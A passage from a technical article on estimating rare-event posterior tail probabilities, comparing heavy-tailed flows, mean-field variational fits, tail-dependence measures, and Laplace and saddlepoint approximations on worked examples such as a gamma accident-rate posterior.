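| Heavy-tailed base, tail weights trained | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Heavy-tailed base, true tail weights | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Final layer, tail weights trained | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Final layer, true tail weights | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The final layer was much better when the tails were very heavy, and all the methods did well when the tails were nearly normal. Hickling and Prangle had difficulty improving variational fits to real posteriors. One reason they give is that tails with fewer than about 2 degrees of freedom were rare there. Effective sample size, however, mainly measures fit in the bulk. A normal fit to a posterior with 10 or 30 degrees of freedom would hardly lower the effective sample size, but it would be badly wrong about probabilities near one in a million.

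The layer's tail weight also depends on the variance of the input it receives from the flow. Hickling and Prangle proved that when this variance is s² instead of 1, the layer behaves as if λ were λs². With λ = 1/3, an input standard deviation of 1.1 lowers the power from 3 to about 2.5. The layer also makes every output heavy-tailed, so Hickling and Prangle set λ to 1/1000 for light-tailed unknowns.

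### Flow matching with heavy tails

*Flow matching* trains a neural network to give the velocity at which points should move so that a simple source distribution gradually becomes the target. Training needs draws from the target, which for a posterior would usually come from an MCMC run. The velocity can have the same steepness problem. *Mirror Flow Matching with Heavy-Tailed Priors for Generative Modeling on Convex Domains* (2025) shows that, with a normal source and a heavy-tailed target, the correct velocity at distance x from the centre can grow like exp(x²) early in the motion. A Student's t source limits this growth.

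If a heavy-tailed source has infinite variance, the average squared error that training minimises can be infinite. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks*, use the fact that a Student's t is a normal distribution with a random scale. They draw the scale first and give the network a summary of it, so that the source is normal at each scale. The average error over scales must still be finite, which they assume separately. They report better recovery of tail statistics than with a normal source on weather data, among other tests.

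*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) transforms the data instead. The method replaces each heavy-tailed coordinate x with sign(x) log(1 + |x|), trains an ordinary flow with a normal source, and reverses the transformation at the end. The transformation turns a power-law tail into an exponential tail, which is light. For the Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, the slope the map needs at the one-in-a-million point drops from 170 to 1.6.

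Pachebat tested the method on simulated data with 10 to 100 coordinates, of which 70% had tails that fell as a power law with exponent between 1.5 and 2.5 and the rest were normal. For the average of the largest 1% of values, the method's median relative error was 0.20 to 0.27, depending on the number of coordinates, compared with 0.49 to 0.73 for Hickling and Prangle's layer and 0.42 to 0.71 for a heavy-tailed base. With 100 coordinates and the heaviest tails, very large errors occurred in 2% of runs with Pachebat's method, 46% with Hickling and Prangle's layer and 59% with the heavy-tailed base. Hickling and Prangle's layer was more accurate for the normal coordinates. The layer did worse when its tail weights were estimated beforehand than when they were trained, so the advantage of fixed weights in the table above may depend on knowing the true values.

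These tests only cover levels up to the one exceeded once in a thousand. Much further out, the method will underestimate tail probabilities. A network with bounded slope is a Lipschitz map, so the flow's output before the last step has at most a normal tail. The last step exponentiates this output, which gives at most a log-normal tail. That tail is heavy but eventually falls faster than any power.

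### Working out the tail from the model

A user can often determine how heavy the posterior's tails are before fitting anything, by checking how the prior times the likelihood behaves as one unknown grows and the others are integrated out.

In the eight-schools model, for example, each school's coaching effect is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each observed result is normal around the school's effect with a known standard error. In one common version, μ has a normal prior and τ has a half-Cauchy prior, whose density falls as τ⁻². Once the effects are averaged out, each of the eight results contributes a factor that falls as 1/τ when τ is large. The posterior density of τ therefore falls as τ⁻¹⁰, and the probability that τ exceeds x falls as x⁻⁹. The effect in a ninth, unobserved school also has a heavy tail with power 9, because its standard deviation is τ, while the effect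 in each observed school has a light tail, because the normal error in its own result makes extreme values very unlikely.

*A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2023) automates much of this work. It describes the tail of a density by the three numbers ν, σ and ρ in x^ν exp(−σx^ρ), and gives rules for how they change when a program adds, multiplies or inverts random quantities. For example, a sum usually has the heavier of its terms' tails, and dividing one standard normal by another gives a density that falls as x⁻². A compiler can apply the rules before drawing any samples and choose a base distribution with matching tails. The rules assume independent quantities and do not cover log-normal tails.

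Matching the variational family's tails to the target's did not always produce a good fit. Liang and colleagues judged the fits by k, which measures how heavy-tailed the importance weights are and should be below 0.7. Matching the tails lowered k from 0.22 to 0.09 for a Cauchy target, but only from 8.2 to 2.9 for an inverse-gamma target, and it raised k from 1.0 to 1.3 for a Student's t target.

For positive unknowns such as variances, software usually fits a normal distribution to the logarithm, which gives a log-normal tail. The posterior of a variance often has a heavier, power-law tail. With ten normal observations, a known mean and a standard vague prior, the variance has an inverse-gamma posterior whose tail probability falls as the inverse fifth power. Consider the level that the variance exceeds with posterior probability one in a million. A log-normal distribution with the same mean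 and variance on the log scale puts that probability at 1.5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low by a factor of about 670,000.

Holding the other unknowns fixed can also give the wrong answer. The 2023 rules do this for one parameter at a time, and the 2022 paper by Liang and colleagues describes a regression coefficient as having a normal tail because its posterior is normal for any fixed noise variance. Averaging over the variance gives the coefficient a Student's t posterior instead. With ten observations and a vague prior on the variance, that posterior has about 10 degrees of freedom, the case in which the matching normal gives a tail probability of 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻⁶.

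Getting the power right makes the remaining errors much easier to bound. If the tail falls as the cube of the threshold and the fitted scale is 10% too small, the estimate is about 27% too low at every distant threshold. Under a normal distribution, the relative error would keep growing with the threshold. It also grows if the fitted power is wrong. With a power of 3.3 instead of 3, the estimate shrinks by an extra factor of two relative to the true probability each time the threshold rises tenfold.

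## Events that depend on several unknowns at once

The heavy-tailed families described above improve the approximation of each unknown's tail separately, but many harmful events happen only when several unknowns take unusual values together. For example, a levee may fail only when the water is high and the soil is weak. The probability of these events depends on how the unknowns are related, which a mean-field fit leaves out.

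Most of this section uses one example, in which two unknowns, X₁ and X₂, have a normal joint posterior. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.9.

### Why each variance shrinks

A mean-field normal fit has one variance for each unknown, v₁ and v₂, and no correlation. Once its means are right, its reverse KL divergence is, apart from a constant,

½ [(v₁ + v₂)/(1 − ρ²) − log v₁ − log v₂]

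Setting the derivative with respect to v₁ to zero gives v₁ = 1 − ρ² = 0.19, the share of the true variance given earlier for this correlation, and v₂ has the same value. This is the variance X₁ would still have if X₂ were known exactly, so the fit leaves out the uncertainty in each unknown that comes from not knowing the other.

The fitted standard deviation is 0.44, so a value of 4 lies 9.2 fitted standard deviations from the mean. The true probability that X₁ exceeds 4 is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the fitted probability is 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

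The shrinkage grows with the number of unknowns. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, showed that if n unknowns all have correlation ρ with one another, the fit multiplies each variance by

(1 − ρ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (1 + (n − 2)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 0.75 for two unknowns and falls towards 0.5 as more are added. The estimated probability that X₁ exceeds 4 is then 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ for two unknowns and about 8 × 10⁻⁹ for a very large number.

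A mean-field fit can have a low reverse KL and accurate means even when its variances are much too small. For 100 unknowns with correlation 0.5, the best fit has a reverse KL of 1.8, or 0.018 per unknown, although it halves every variance. Han and Yang (2019), in *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes*, proved that in a broad class of models the centre of a mean-field fit agrees with the maximum likelihood estimate, apart from errors that shrink faster than the estimate's uncertainty. They also found that the fit underestimates variances more in models with a separate hidden variable for each observation, because it ignores the dependence between those variables and the parameters.

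The pattern is less regular when the posterior is not normal. Margossian and Saul tested five Bayesian models and found that the fits underestimated variances on average but overestimated some in one version of the eight-schools model.

### Both unknowns high, or far apart

Forward KL gives both unknowns in the example their correct variance of 1 but still treats them as independent. The table compares this fit with the reverse KL fit and with one that matches the determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of the posterior's overall volume.

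| | Variance of each | X₁ above 4 | Both above 3 | X₁ − X₂ above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse KL fit | 0.19 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 9 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fit with correct determinant | 0.44 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.016 |
| Fit with correct variances | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.079 |

In the true posterior, X₁ exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, and when it does, X₂ also exceeds 3 about 45% of the time. Treating the unknowns as independent replaces that 45% with 0.135%, so the estimated probability that both exceed 3 is too low by a factor of about 330, even though both variances are correct. Some estimators for language models make a similar independence assumption about internal activations.

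The error is in the opposite direction for the difference X₁ − X₂. Its true variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, because the two unknowns tend to move together. Under the reverse KL fit, its variance is the sum of the two fitted variances, 0.38, so the fit overestimates the probability that the difference exceeds 2 by a factor of 150. The fit with correct variances overestimates it by a factor of 20,000.

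Assuming independence leads to much less error when either unknown can cause the event alone. The probability that at least one of the two exceeds 3 is 2.1 × 10⁻³, and the independent fit with correct variances gives 2.7 × 10⁻³.

No choice of objective removes the problem. Margossian and colleagues proved that when the unknowns are correlated, a fit that treats them as independent can match at most one of three things: the variances, the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix (which reverse KL matches here), and the determinant of the covariance matrix. Matching the probability that both unknowns exceed 3 would require variances of about 2.3, which would overestimate the probability that X₁ exceeds 4 by a factor of 140. They also studied score-based divergences, which compare the slopes of the two log densities. In the example, these give variances of 0.10 or 1.8, depending on the direction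 of the divergence, and for some posteriors the fitted variance collapses to zero or grows without limit.

### Predictions near the data and away from them

Errors in both directions also occur in regression. If X₁ and X₂ are the coefficients of two inputs, X₁ − X₂ is the prediction at the input (1, −1) and X₁ + X₂ is the prediction at (1, 1). A posterior correlation of 0.9 would arise if the training inputs lay mostly along the direction (1, −1), because these data determine the difference well and the sum poorly.

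Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) analysed this case in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, for linear regression with known noise and the same prior variance for every coefficient. They proved that the ratio of fitted to exact variance averages 1 across the principal axes of the posterior, so a fit that is too narrow along some axes must be too wide along others. In the example, the ratio is 0.38/0.2 = 1.9 for the difference and 0.38/3.8 = 0.1 for the sum, which average exactly 1. Odgers and colleagues also proved that, averaged over the training inputs, the fit's predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one.

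This makes an ordinary check misleading. Someone who tests the fit on inputs like the training data will find that it overstates the uncertainty, and may conclude that it is cautious. But at the input (1, 1), the probability that the prediction exceeds 6 is 1.0 × 10⁻³, and the fit puts it at 10⁻²². The narrow posterior would therefore distort an estimate of rare failures on unfamiliar inputs, as it did the predictive reliability index.

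The overestimate near the data can become very large when there are many coefficients. Each fitted variance is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances along the posterior's axes. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data reduce the variance to 0.01 along one direction that involves all the coefficients equally. With two coefficients, the fitted variance along that direction is 0.02. With 1,024 coefficients it is 0.91, because the 1,023 directions the data don't inform have nearly all the weight in the mean. For an input of length 1 in that direction, the exact probability that the prediction exceeds its mean by more than 0.5 is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, but the fit gives 0.30. In an experiment of this kind with 1,024 coefficients, Odgers and colleagues found the fit's predictions nearly indistinguishable from the prior's.

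A common adjustment multiplies the whole fitted covariance by a number T, called the temperature. In the example, T would have to be 0.53 to correct the difference and 10 to correct the sum. Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict in regressions on real data with 500 features. The best match to the exact predictions needed T below 1 for inputs like the training data, and higher values, often above 1, for unfamiliar inputs. Their evidence on neural networks is preliminary because it comes from two networks trained on a simple curve. The larger network had much wider intervals.

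### Correct correlations are not enough

A normal fit with a full covariance matrix would reproduce the example exactly, because the posterior is normal. Other posteriors can have the same correlation and a very different chance that both unknowns are extreme. The *coefficient of tail dependence* measures this chance. Let the level u of a variable be the value that it exceeds with probability u. Then

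λ = limit, as u shrinks to 0, of P(X₁ exceeds its level u, given that X₂ exceeds its level u)

For a normal dependence structure, λ is 0 whatever the correlation, as long as it is below 1. Extremes in the two variables become independent in the limit. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, give the formula for two variables with a joint Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom:

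λ = 2 P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

Here T has a Student's t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. The table shows how often the second variable exceeds its level when the first does.

| Correlation | Normal, u = 10⁻³ | Normal, u = 10⁻⁶ | Normal, u = 10⁻⁹ | Student's t with ν = 3, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.0045 | 0.0004 | 0.31 |

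If two variables have the dependence of a Student's t with a correlation of 0.5, a normal dependence structure makes the probability that both exceed their one-in-a-million levels about 70 times too small. Giving each variable a heavier tail does not correct this, because the tail-dependence coefficient λ depends only on how the variables are related. The joint Student's t has a λ of 0.12 even at zero correlation. In a posterior, such dependence often comes from an uncertain scale that several unknowns share, such as the noise variance in a regression. When the scale is large, all of them are more likely to be extreme.

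A λ of zero does not mean that the variables are independent in the tail, as *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out. The 0.0045 in the table is 4,500 times what independence would give. In *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) use an exponent to describe the remaining dependence. Under normal dependence with correlation ρ, the probability that both variables fall in their top fraction u shrinks roughly as u^(2/(1+ρ)) as u approaches zero. The exponent is 1.33 for a correlation of 0.5 and 2 for independent variables.

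Furman and colleagues also warn that λ measures dependence only at equally rare levels. They describe a dependence structure for which λ is 0.25 but the same measure reaches 0.5 when one level is rarer than the other. For a normal structure with positive correlation, they prove that equal levels are the worst case.

Checking pairs of variables can also miss a relation among three. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal quantities, and let X₃ equal (X₁ + X₂)/√2 plus a tiny amount of noise. Extremes in any two become independent in the limit. But if X₁ and X₂ both exceed 3, (X₁ + X₂)/√2 exceeds 4.2, so X₃ almost certainly exceeds 3 as well. All three exceed 3 with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, while multiplying the three separate probabilities gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. If the three quantities represented safeguards that fail above 3, the third would add almost no protection when the other two had failed.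 Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2024), in *Asymptotic independence in higher dimensions and its implications on risk management*, define a stricter condition, mutual asymptotic independence, that rules out such cases, and work out which normal correlation matrices satisfy it.

Posterior draws are rarely enough to determine which dependence structure is right, because few of them fall in the tail. Of 4,000 independent draws, only about four exceed a variable's one-in-a-thousand level. Frahm and colleagues describe the same difficulty with data, where a high threshold leaves few observations for estimating the tail-dependence coefficient λ and a lower one biases the estimate.

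### Joining the unknowns that matter

The most direct remedy is to fit the full covariance matrix. With 1,000 unknowns, this means fitting 500,500 variances and covariances instead of 1,000 variances, and the tail dependence is still zero.

Structured families use fewer parameters and devote them to the relations that matter most. In a star-structured fit, the other unknowns are independent of each other given one central unknown. This suits models in which many effects share a scale, and it can represent tail dependence if that scale is the central unknown and has a heavy enough tail. *Theory and computation for structured variational inference* (2025) proves error bounds for such fits, under conditions on the posterior. The corresponding bound for mean-field fits has extra terms for the interactions between the central unknown and the others. *Stepwise Variational Inference with Vine Copulas*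 (2026) instead builds the joint dependence from relations between pairs of variables.

A simpler option is to divide the unknowns into groups, keep the dependence within each group and ignore it between groups. *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions* (2025) proves that, for one model of networks with overlapping communities, a partly grouped fit is accurate but a fully factorised one is not. The proof measures accuracy by KL divergence, so it does not cover tail probabilities.

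When a fit treats groups of parameters as independent, the groups have to suit the event. *Tail Halos* (2026) uses one group of regression coefficients for each variable's own distribution and another for the dependence between the variables. The probability that two variables are extreme together depends on at least three of these groups, which the fit treats as independent.

Han and Yang refit the mean-field approximation many times with random weights on the observations to recover the uncertainty that a single fit loses. They use the centres of the fits as draws from the posterior. The centres are accurate, so their spread and correlations approximate the posterior's. Each draw requires a refit, so estimating a rare event's probability by counting how often it occurs among these draws still takes as many refits as direct counting takes draws.

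To check whether the grouping matters for a particular event, a user can refit the model with the event's unknowns in one group and compare the two estimates. In the two-unknown example, refitting raises the estimated probability that both exceed 3 from 9 × 10⁻²⁴ to the correct 6.1 × 10⁻⁴.

A large change shows that the original estimate was wrong, but the new one may be wrong too. Suppose a third unknown has a correlation of 0.9 with both X₁ and X₂. Grouping only X₁ and X₂ raises the estimated probability that X₁ exceeds 4 from 10⁻²⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²⁰. This is still far below the true value of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ because the group's variances leave out the uncertainty that comes from the third unknown.

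The check can also show no change when the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are related only through X₃, as the effects in a hierarchical model are related through a shared mean. If each has a correlation of about 0.95 with X₃, their correlation is 0.9. They are independent once X₃ is known, so grouping X₁ and X₂ without X₃ leaves the fit unchanged. Both fits give X₁ and X₂ a variance of 0.1 each and put the probability that both exceed 3 at 10⁻⁴². Adding X₃ to the group corrects the estimate. The group should therefore include any unknowns in the model that connect those in the event, and the user should keep adding them until the estimate stops changing.

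When the group becomes too large to fit, a short MCMC run can check the approximation on a milder version of the event. In the two-unknown example, both unknowns exceed 1 with probability 0.115, but the reverse KL fit gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The milder event would occur about 460 times in 4,000 independent draws, compared with fewer than one expected occurrence under the fit. This test detects missing correlation but is of little use for detecting tail dependence, because normal and Student's t structures with the same correlation differ little at such moderate values.

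## Normal, Laplace and saddlepoint formulas in the far tail

An analytic formula estimates a tail probability from a few numbers, such as the posterior's mean and variance or its curvature at the peak, so it has no sampling error. But it extends a simple shape from the centre of the distribution into the tail, which can cause errors far larger than any sampling error.

The formulas are easiest to compare on a posterior whose tail is known exactly. Suppose that a type of accident happened 10 times last year, that the yearly count has a Poisson distribution with unknown rate X, and that the prior for X is proportional to 1/x. The posterior density is then proportional to x⁹e^(−x), a gamma distribution with shape 10 and rate 1. The exact probability that the true rate is above 30 is

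P(X > 30) = e^(−30) (1 + 30 + 30²/2! + … + 30⁹/9!) = 7.12 × 10⁻⁶

### Matching the mean and variance

The simplest formula replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same mean m and standard deviation s:

P(X > x) ≈ Φ(−(x − m)/s)

This gamma distribution has mean 10 and variance 10, so 30 lies 20/√10 = 6.32 standard deviations above the mean. The normal estimate of the probability of exceeding 30 is Φ(−6.32) = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 56,000 times too low. The normal density falls as exp(−(x − 10)²/20), while the gamma density falls more slowly than e^(−x), so the error grows quickly with the threshold. At a threshold of 40, the normal estimate is about 3 trillion times too low.

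### Laplace's method on different scales

For a posterior density p with its peak at x̂, the parabola in Laplace's method is

log p(x) ≈ log p(x̂) − (x − x̂)²/(2s²), with 1/s² = −(log p)″(x̂)

For the gamma posterior, log p(x) is 9 log x − x plus a constant. Its slope, 9/x − 1, is zero at x̂ = 9, and its second derivative there is −9/81 = −1/9, so the Laplace approximation has standard deviation s = 3. The threshold is (30 − 9)/3 = 7 standard deviations above the mode, and the Laplace estimate of the tail probability is Φ(−7) = 1.3 × 10⁻¹², which is too low by a factor of more than five million.

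The user could equally well apply the method to y = log X. Changing the variable multiplies the density by x, so the log density becomes 10y − e^y, which peaks at y = log 10 and has second derivative −10 there. The threshold is log 30 − log 10 = 1.10 above the peak, or 3.47 standard deviations. The estimate is Φ(−3.47) = 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 36 times too high.

Both fits match their log density perfectly at the peak, so the error comes from how the log density bends further out. On the original scale, the true log density at 30 is 10.2 below its peak, but the parabola has dropped by 24.5. On the log scale, e^y grows so fast that the true log density drops by 9.0, while the parabola drops by only 6.0. The first parabola is too steep and the second too shallow, so the estimates are wrong in opposite directions. Scales between these two give errors in between:

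| Scale | Peak | Standard deviation | Threshold, in standard deviations from the peak | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 3 | 7.00 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 5.6 million times too low |
| √x | 3.08 | 0.5 | 4.79 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.5 times too low |
| Cube root of x | 2.13 | 0.228 | 4.28 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 times too high |
| log x | 2.30 | 0.316 | 3.47 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 36 times too high |

Hobbhahn and Hennig (2021), in *Laplace Matching for fast Approximate Inference in Latent Gaussian Models*, choose the scale by looking for a transformation that makes forward KL small. They give formulas for the gamma distribution on the log and square-root scales. They also point out that some distributions have no valid Laplace approximation on their original scale, such as the exponential, whose density is highest at zero and has no peak to expand around. Their criterion averages over the whole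 distribution, so it doesn't identify the best scale for a particular threshold.

How the normal is fitted on the log scale matters much less than the choice of scale. *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference* (2024) gives three normal fits to the logarithm of a gamma variable. For shape 10, Laplace's method gives a tail probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, matching the mean and variance of log X gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, and minimising reverse KL gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. All three are at least 20 times too high.

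A user who doesn't know the exact answer can still apply Laplace's method on two scales and compare the results. Here they differ by a factor of 200 million, which shows that the curvature at the peak gives almost no information about this tail. The cube root works well for gamma distributions, but another posterior may need a different transformation.

### Moving the threshold to the centre

Saddlepoint methods use the normal approximation only near the centre of a distribution, where it is accurate. They first reweight the distribution so that the threshold becomes its mean. This needs the *cumulant generating function*

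K(t) = log(average of e^(tX))

The *tilted* density, e^(tx − K(t)) p(x), has mean K′(t) and variance K″(t). For the gamma posterior, K(t) = −10 log(1 − t) for t below 1, and the tilted density is gamma with shape 10 and rate 1 − t. Setting K′(t) = 10/(1 − t) equal to 30 gives t = 2/3. The tilted distribution then has mean 30 and variance 90.

Undoing the reweighting splits the tail probability into two factors:

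P(X > x) = e^(K(t) − tx) × (average over the tilted distribution of e^(−t(X − x)), counting only X > x)

The first factor is exact, and here it equals 3¹⁰ × e^(−20) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Because the second factor cannot exceed 1, the first is an upper bound on the probability, known as the Chernoff bound. Here the bound is 17 times the true value. The exact second factor is 0.0585. Replacing the tilted gamma with a normal distribution of mean 30 and variance 90 gives 0.0616 instead, so the estimated probability is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 5% too high. *The saddlepoint approximation for averages of conditionally independent random variables* (Niu, Ray Choudhury and Katsevich, 2025) attributes this version to Robinson.

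The tilted distribution also works well for importance sampling, which avoids the normal approximation. About 790 draws from it would estimate the probability to within 10%.

The most common saddlepoint formula for tail probabilities is the one Lugannani and Rice published in 1980. With t chosen so that K′(t) = x, it is

P(X > x) ≈ Φ(−r) + φ(r) (1/u − 1/r), where r = √(2(tx − K(t))) and u = t √K″(t)

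for thresholds above the mean, with φ the standard normal density. *Saddlepoint methods in portfolio theory* (2012) outlines the derivation. It writes the tail probability as an integral that contains the factor 1/t, which becomes infinite at t = 0, the value that corresponds to a threshold at the mean. Lugannani and Rice split off the part with this singularity, integrate it exactly, and approximate the rest. *Robust and accurate data enrichment statistics* (2010) notes that a simpler formula without this step performs poorly near the mean and becomes infinite there.

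For the gamma posterior the calculation is short:

- r = √(2(20 − 10 log 3)) = 4.246
- u = (2/3) × √90 = 6.325
- Φ(−r) = 1.089 × 10⁻⁵ and φ(r) = 4.855 × 10⁻⁵
- estimate = 1.089 × 10⁻⁵ + 4.855 × 10⁻⁵ × (0.1581 − 0.2355) = 7.13 × 10⁻⁶

The error is 0.07%, but the gamma distribution is a favourable case. The corresponding saddlepoint formula for its density is wrong by the same factor, 1.008, at every x, so it gets the shape of the tail exactly right.

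### Working from the density instead

A user with a posterior usually has a formula for its density, up to a constant, but no cumulant generating function. Closely related formulas need only the density. Dudley and Haughton (2002), in *Asymptotic normality with small relative errors of posterior probabilities of half-spaces*, start from the log likelihood. Let Λ be its highest value minus its highest value on the boundary of the event. Their approximation is

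P(event | data) ≈ Φ(−√(2Λ))

In the accident example the log likelihood is 10 log x − x, so Λ = 20 − 10 log 3 and √(2Λ) = 4.246, the same as r above. The estimate is Φ(−4.246) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, which is 53% too high. This formula ignores the prior. It gives the same answer on every scale because changing the scale doesn't change the likelihood of a parameter value.

Bortolato, Bertolino and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Discrepancy Measure*, use a more accurate version that includes the prior. Let ℓ be the log likelihood, x̂ its peak and π the prior density. Then, for a threshold above x̂,

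P(X > x) ≈ Φ(−r − log(u/r)/r), where r = √(2(ℓ(x̂) − ℓ(x))) and u = |ℓ′(x)| π(x̂) / (π(x) √(−ℓ″(x̂)))

For the gamma posterior, r and u are again 4.246 and 6.325, and the estimate is 7.13 × 10⁻⁶.

| Formula | Estimate | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, same mean and variance | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | mean and variance |
| Laplace on the original scale | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | peak and curvature |
| Laplace on the log scale | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | peak and curvature |
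| Dudley and Haughton | 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ | likelihood at its peak and at the threshold |
| Tilting, then a normal | 7.50 × 10⁻⁶ | cumulant generating function |
| Lugannani-Rice | 7.13 × 10⁻⁶ | cumulant generating function |
| Density version | 7.13 × 10⁻⁶ | likelihood, its slope and curvature, and prior |
| *Exact* | *7.12 × 10⁻⁶* | |

The density version also works for some heavy tails. The average time between accidents is 1/X years, and its tail probability falls as the inverse tenth power of the threshold. The exact probability that it exceeds one year is 1.114 × 10⁻⁷, and the formula for the lower tail of X gives 1.115 × 10⁻⁷.

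The saddlepoint formula can also estimate a posterior predictive probability if the future outcome is treated as one more unknown. In the earlier example of 20 exponential losses, the next loss exceeds 13.8 times the average past loss with predictive probability 2.74 × 10⁻⁵. Let y be the next loss in units of that average. For each y, the user maximises the joint density of log y and the log loss rate over the rate. The log of this maximum is log y − 21 log(20 + y), up to a constant, and it replaces ℓ in the formula, with a flat prior on log y. This gives r = 3.84, u = 7.77 and an estimate of 2.85 × 10⁻⁵, which is 4% too high.

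When there are unknowns besides the quantity of interest, u gains a factor that compares the curvature in those other unknowns at the threshold and at the peak. This factor is 1 in the loss example. With the extra unknowns, each estimate takes two optimisations, one over all the unknowns and one with the quantity of interest fixed at its threshold. Engineers use a similar expansion around the most likely failure point.

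### When the relative error is provably small

Dudley and Haughton proved that their simple formula has a small relative error under fairly general conditions. The event must be a half-space, meaning that a weighted sum of the parameters exceeds a level. The observations must be independent and come from one distribution, which need not belong to the model. The prior density must be continuous and positive everywhere, and the likelihood must be smooth. There must be a single best parameter value, so that the likelihood away from it becomes exponentially small as data accumulate.

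Under these conditions, for any tolerance ε and enough data, every half-space that excludes the best-fitting parameter value has either an estimate within a factor of 1 + ε of the posterior probability, or an estimate and a posterior probability that are both exponentially small in the number of observations. In the second case, the theorem does not limit the ratio between them. A half-space whose boundary is a fixed distance from the best-fitting value falls into the second case as data accumulate.

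Their numerical tests suggest that the ratio can stay close to 1 even then. They considered the posterior probability, given n trials and the standard Jeffreys prior, that the success probability is 0.7 or less. For the first three rows of the table, they chose the number of successes that gave their formula its largest relative error among cases where this posterior probability was at least 1/n². The last row comes from a series of tests in which they held the observed share of successes at 0.74 as n grew.

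| Trials | Successes | Exact probability | Error of the normal fit | Error of Dudley and Haughton's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | −94% | −9.1% |
| 500 | 394 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | −83% | −3.4% |
| 5,000 | 3,671 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | −53% | −1.2% |
| 5,000 | 3,700 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −71% | −1.4% |

The normal fit has its mean at the observed share of successes and takes its variance from the posterior's curvature there. Even with 5,000 trials, its tail probability is too low by a factor of two or three. With a uniform prior, the error of Dudley and Haughton's formula grows to −36% for 50 trials and −4.9% for 5,000, because it ignores the prior. Refinements that include the prior reduce the error to a few per cent or less in all these cases. Dudley and Haughton caution that the tests have only one unknown, and that errors could be larger for one parameter of a larger model.

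Most theorems about saddlepoint formulas concern sums or averages of many independent terms. For the density of an average, *Extreme value theory for singular subspace estimation in the matrix denoising model* (2025) explains that the saddlepoint formula controls the relative error at every point as the number of terms grows. Edgeworth expansions, which correct a normal approximation with polynomial terms, control only the absolute error. *Saddle Point Approximation and Central Limit Theorem for Densities in High Dimensions* (2025) obtains a relative error of order d²/n for averages of n vectors with d coordinates, within a specified region.

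Niu, Ray Choudhury and Katsevich proved that the relative error of the Lugannani-Rice formula for the tail probability of an average vanishes as the number of terms, n, grows. The terms can be discrete or continuous, but their tails must fall at least exponentially fast and their average variance must not shrink to zero. The cutoff must also approach the mean of the average, at any speed. A fixed small probability meets this last condition. For example, the level that an average exceeds with probability one in a million is about 4.75/√n standard deviations of a single term above the mean. They did not establish how fast the error shrinks.

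Niu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Saddlepoint approximations for plug-in resampling*, give a bound for a finite number of terms. They need it for genetic studies that test very large numbers of hypotheses, where simulating tiny probabilities is slow and the formula is up to 250 times faster. Each term must have mean zero, and its moments must satisfy

|average of sᵏ| ≤ (k!/2) b^(k−2) v for every k from 3 upwards

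where v is the term's variance and b is a constant. If all terms have the same v and b, the relative error is at most

C (b/√v) (1 + Z)/√n

where Z is the distance of the threshold from the mean in standard deviations. The bound holds only if this expression without C, and also bZ/√(nv), lie below another constant c.

The guarantee weakens further into the tail, and Niu, Huang and colleagues don't specify C and c. A gamma variable with shape 10 is the sum of ten exponential variables, which, once centred, satisfy the moment condition with v = b = 1. At the threshold of 30, Z is 6.32 and the bound is 2.3 times C, while the actual error is 0.07%. The theorem therefore shows how accuracy improves with the number of terms but doesn't guarantee the accuracy of a particular estimate.

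When the terms record rare yes-or-no events, each with probability p, the bound depends more on the expected number of events, np, than on n. Niu, Huang and colleagues also found a case where the actual error is of order 1/√(np), because counts are whole numbers and the ordinary formula treats them as continuous.

Most posteriors are not sums of independent terms, but a total of many independent losses is one once the parameters are fixed. A user can therefore apply Lugannani-Rice for each posterior draw of the parameters and average the resulting tail probabilities. The averaging has to come last because uncertain parameters usually make the total heavy-tailed.

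### Where saddlepoint formulas break down

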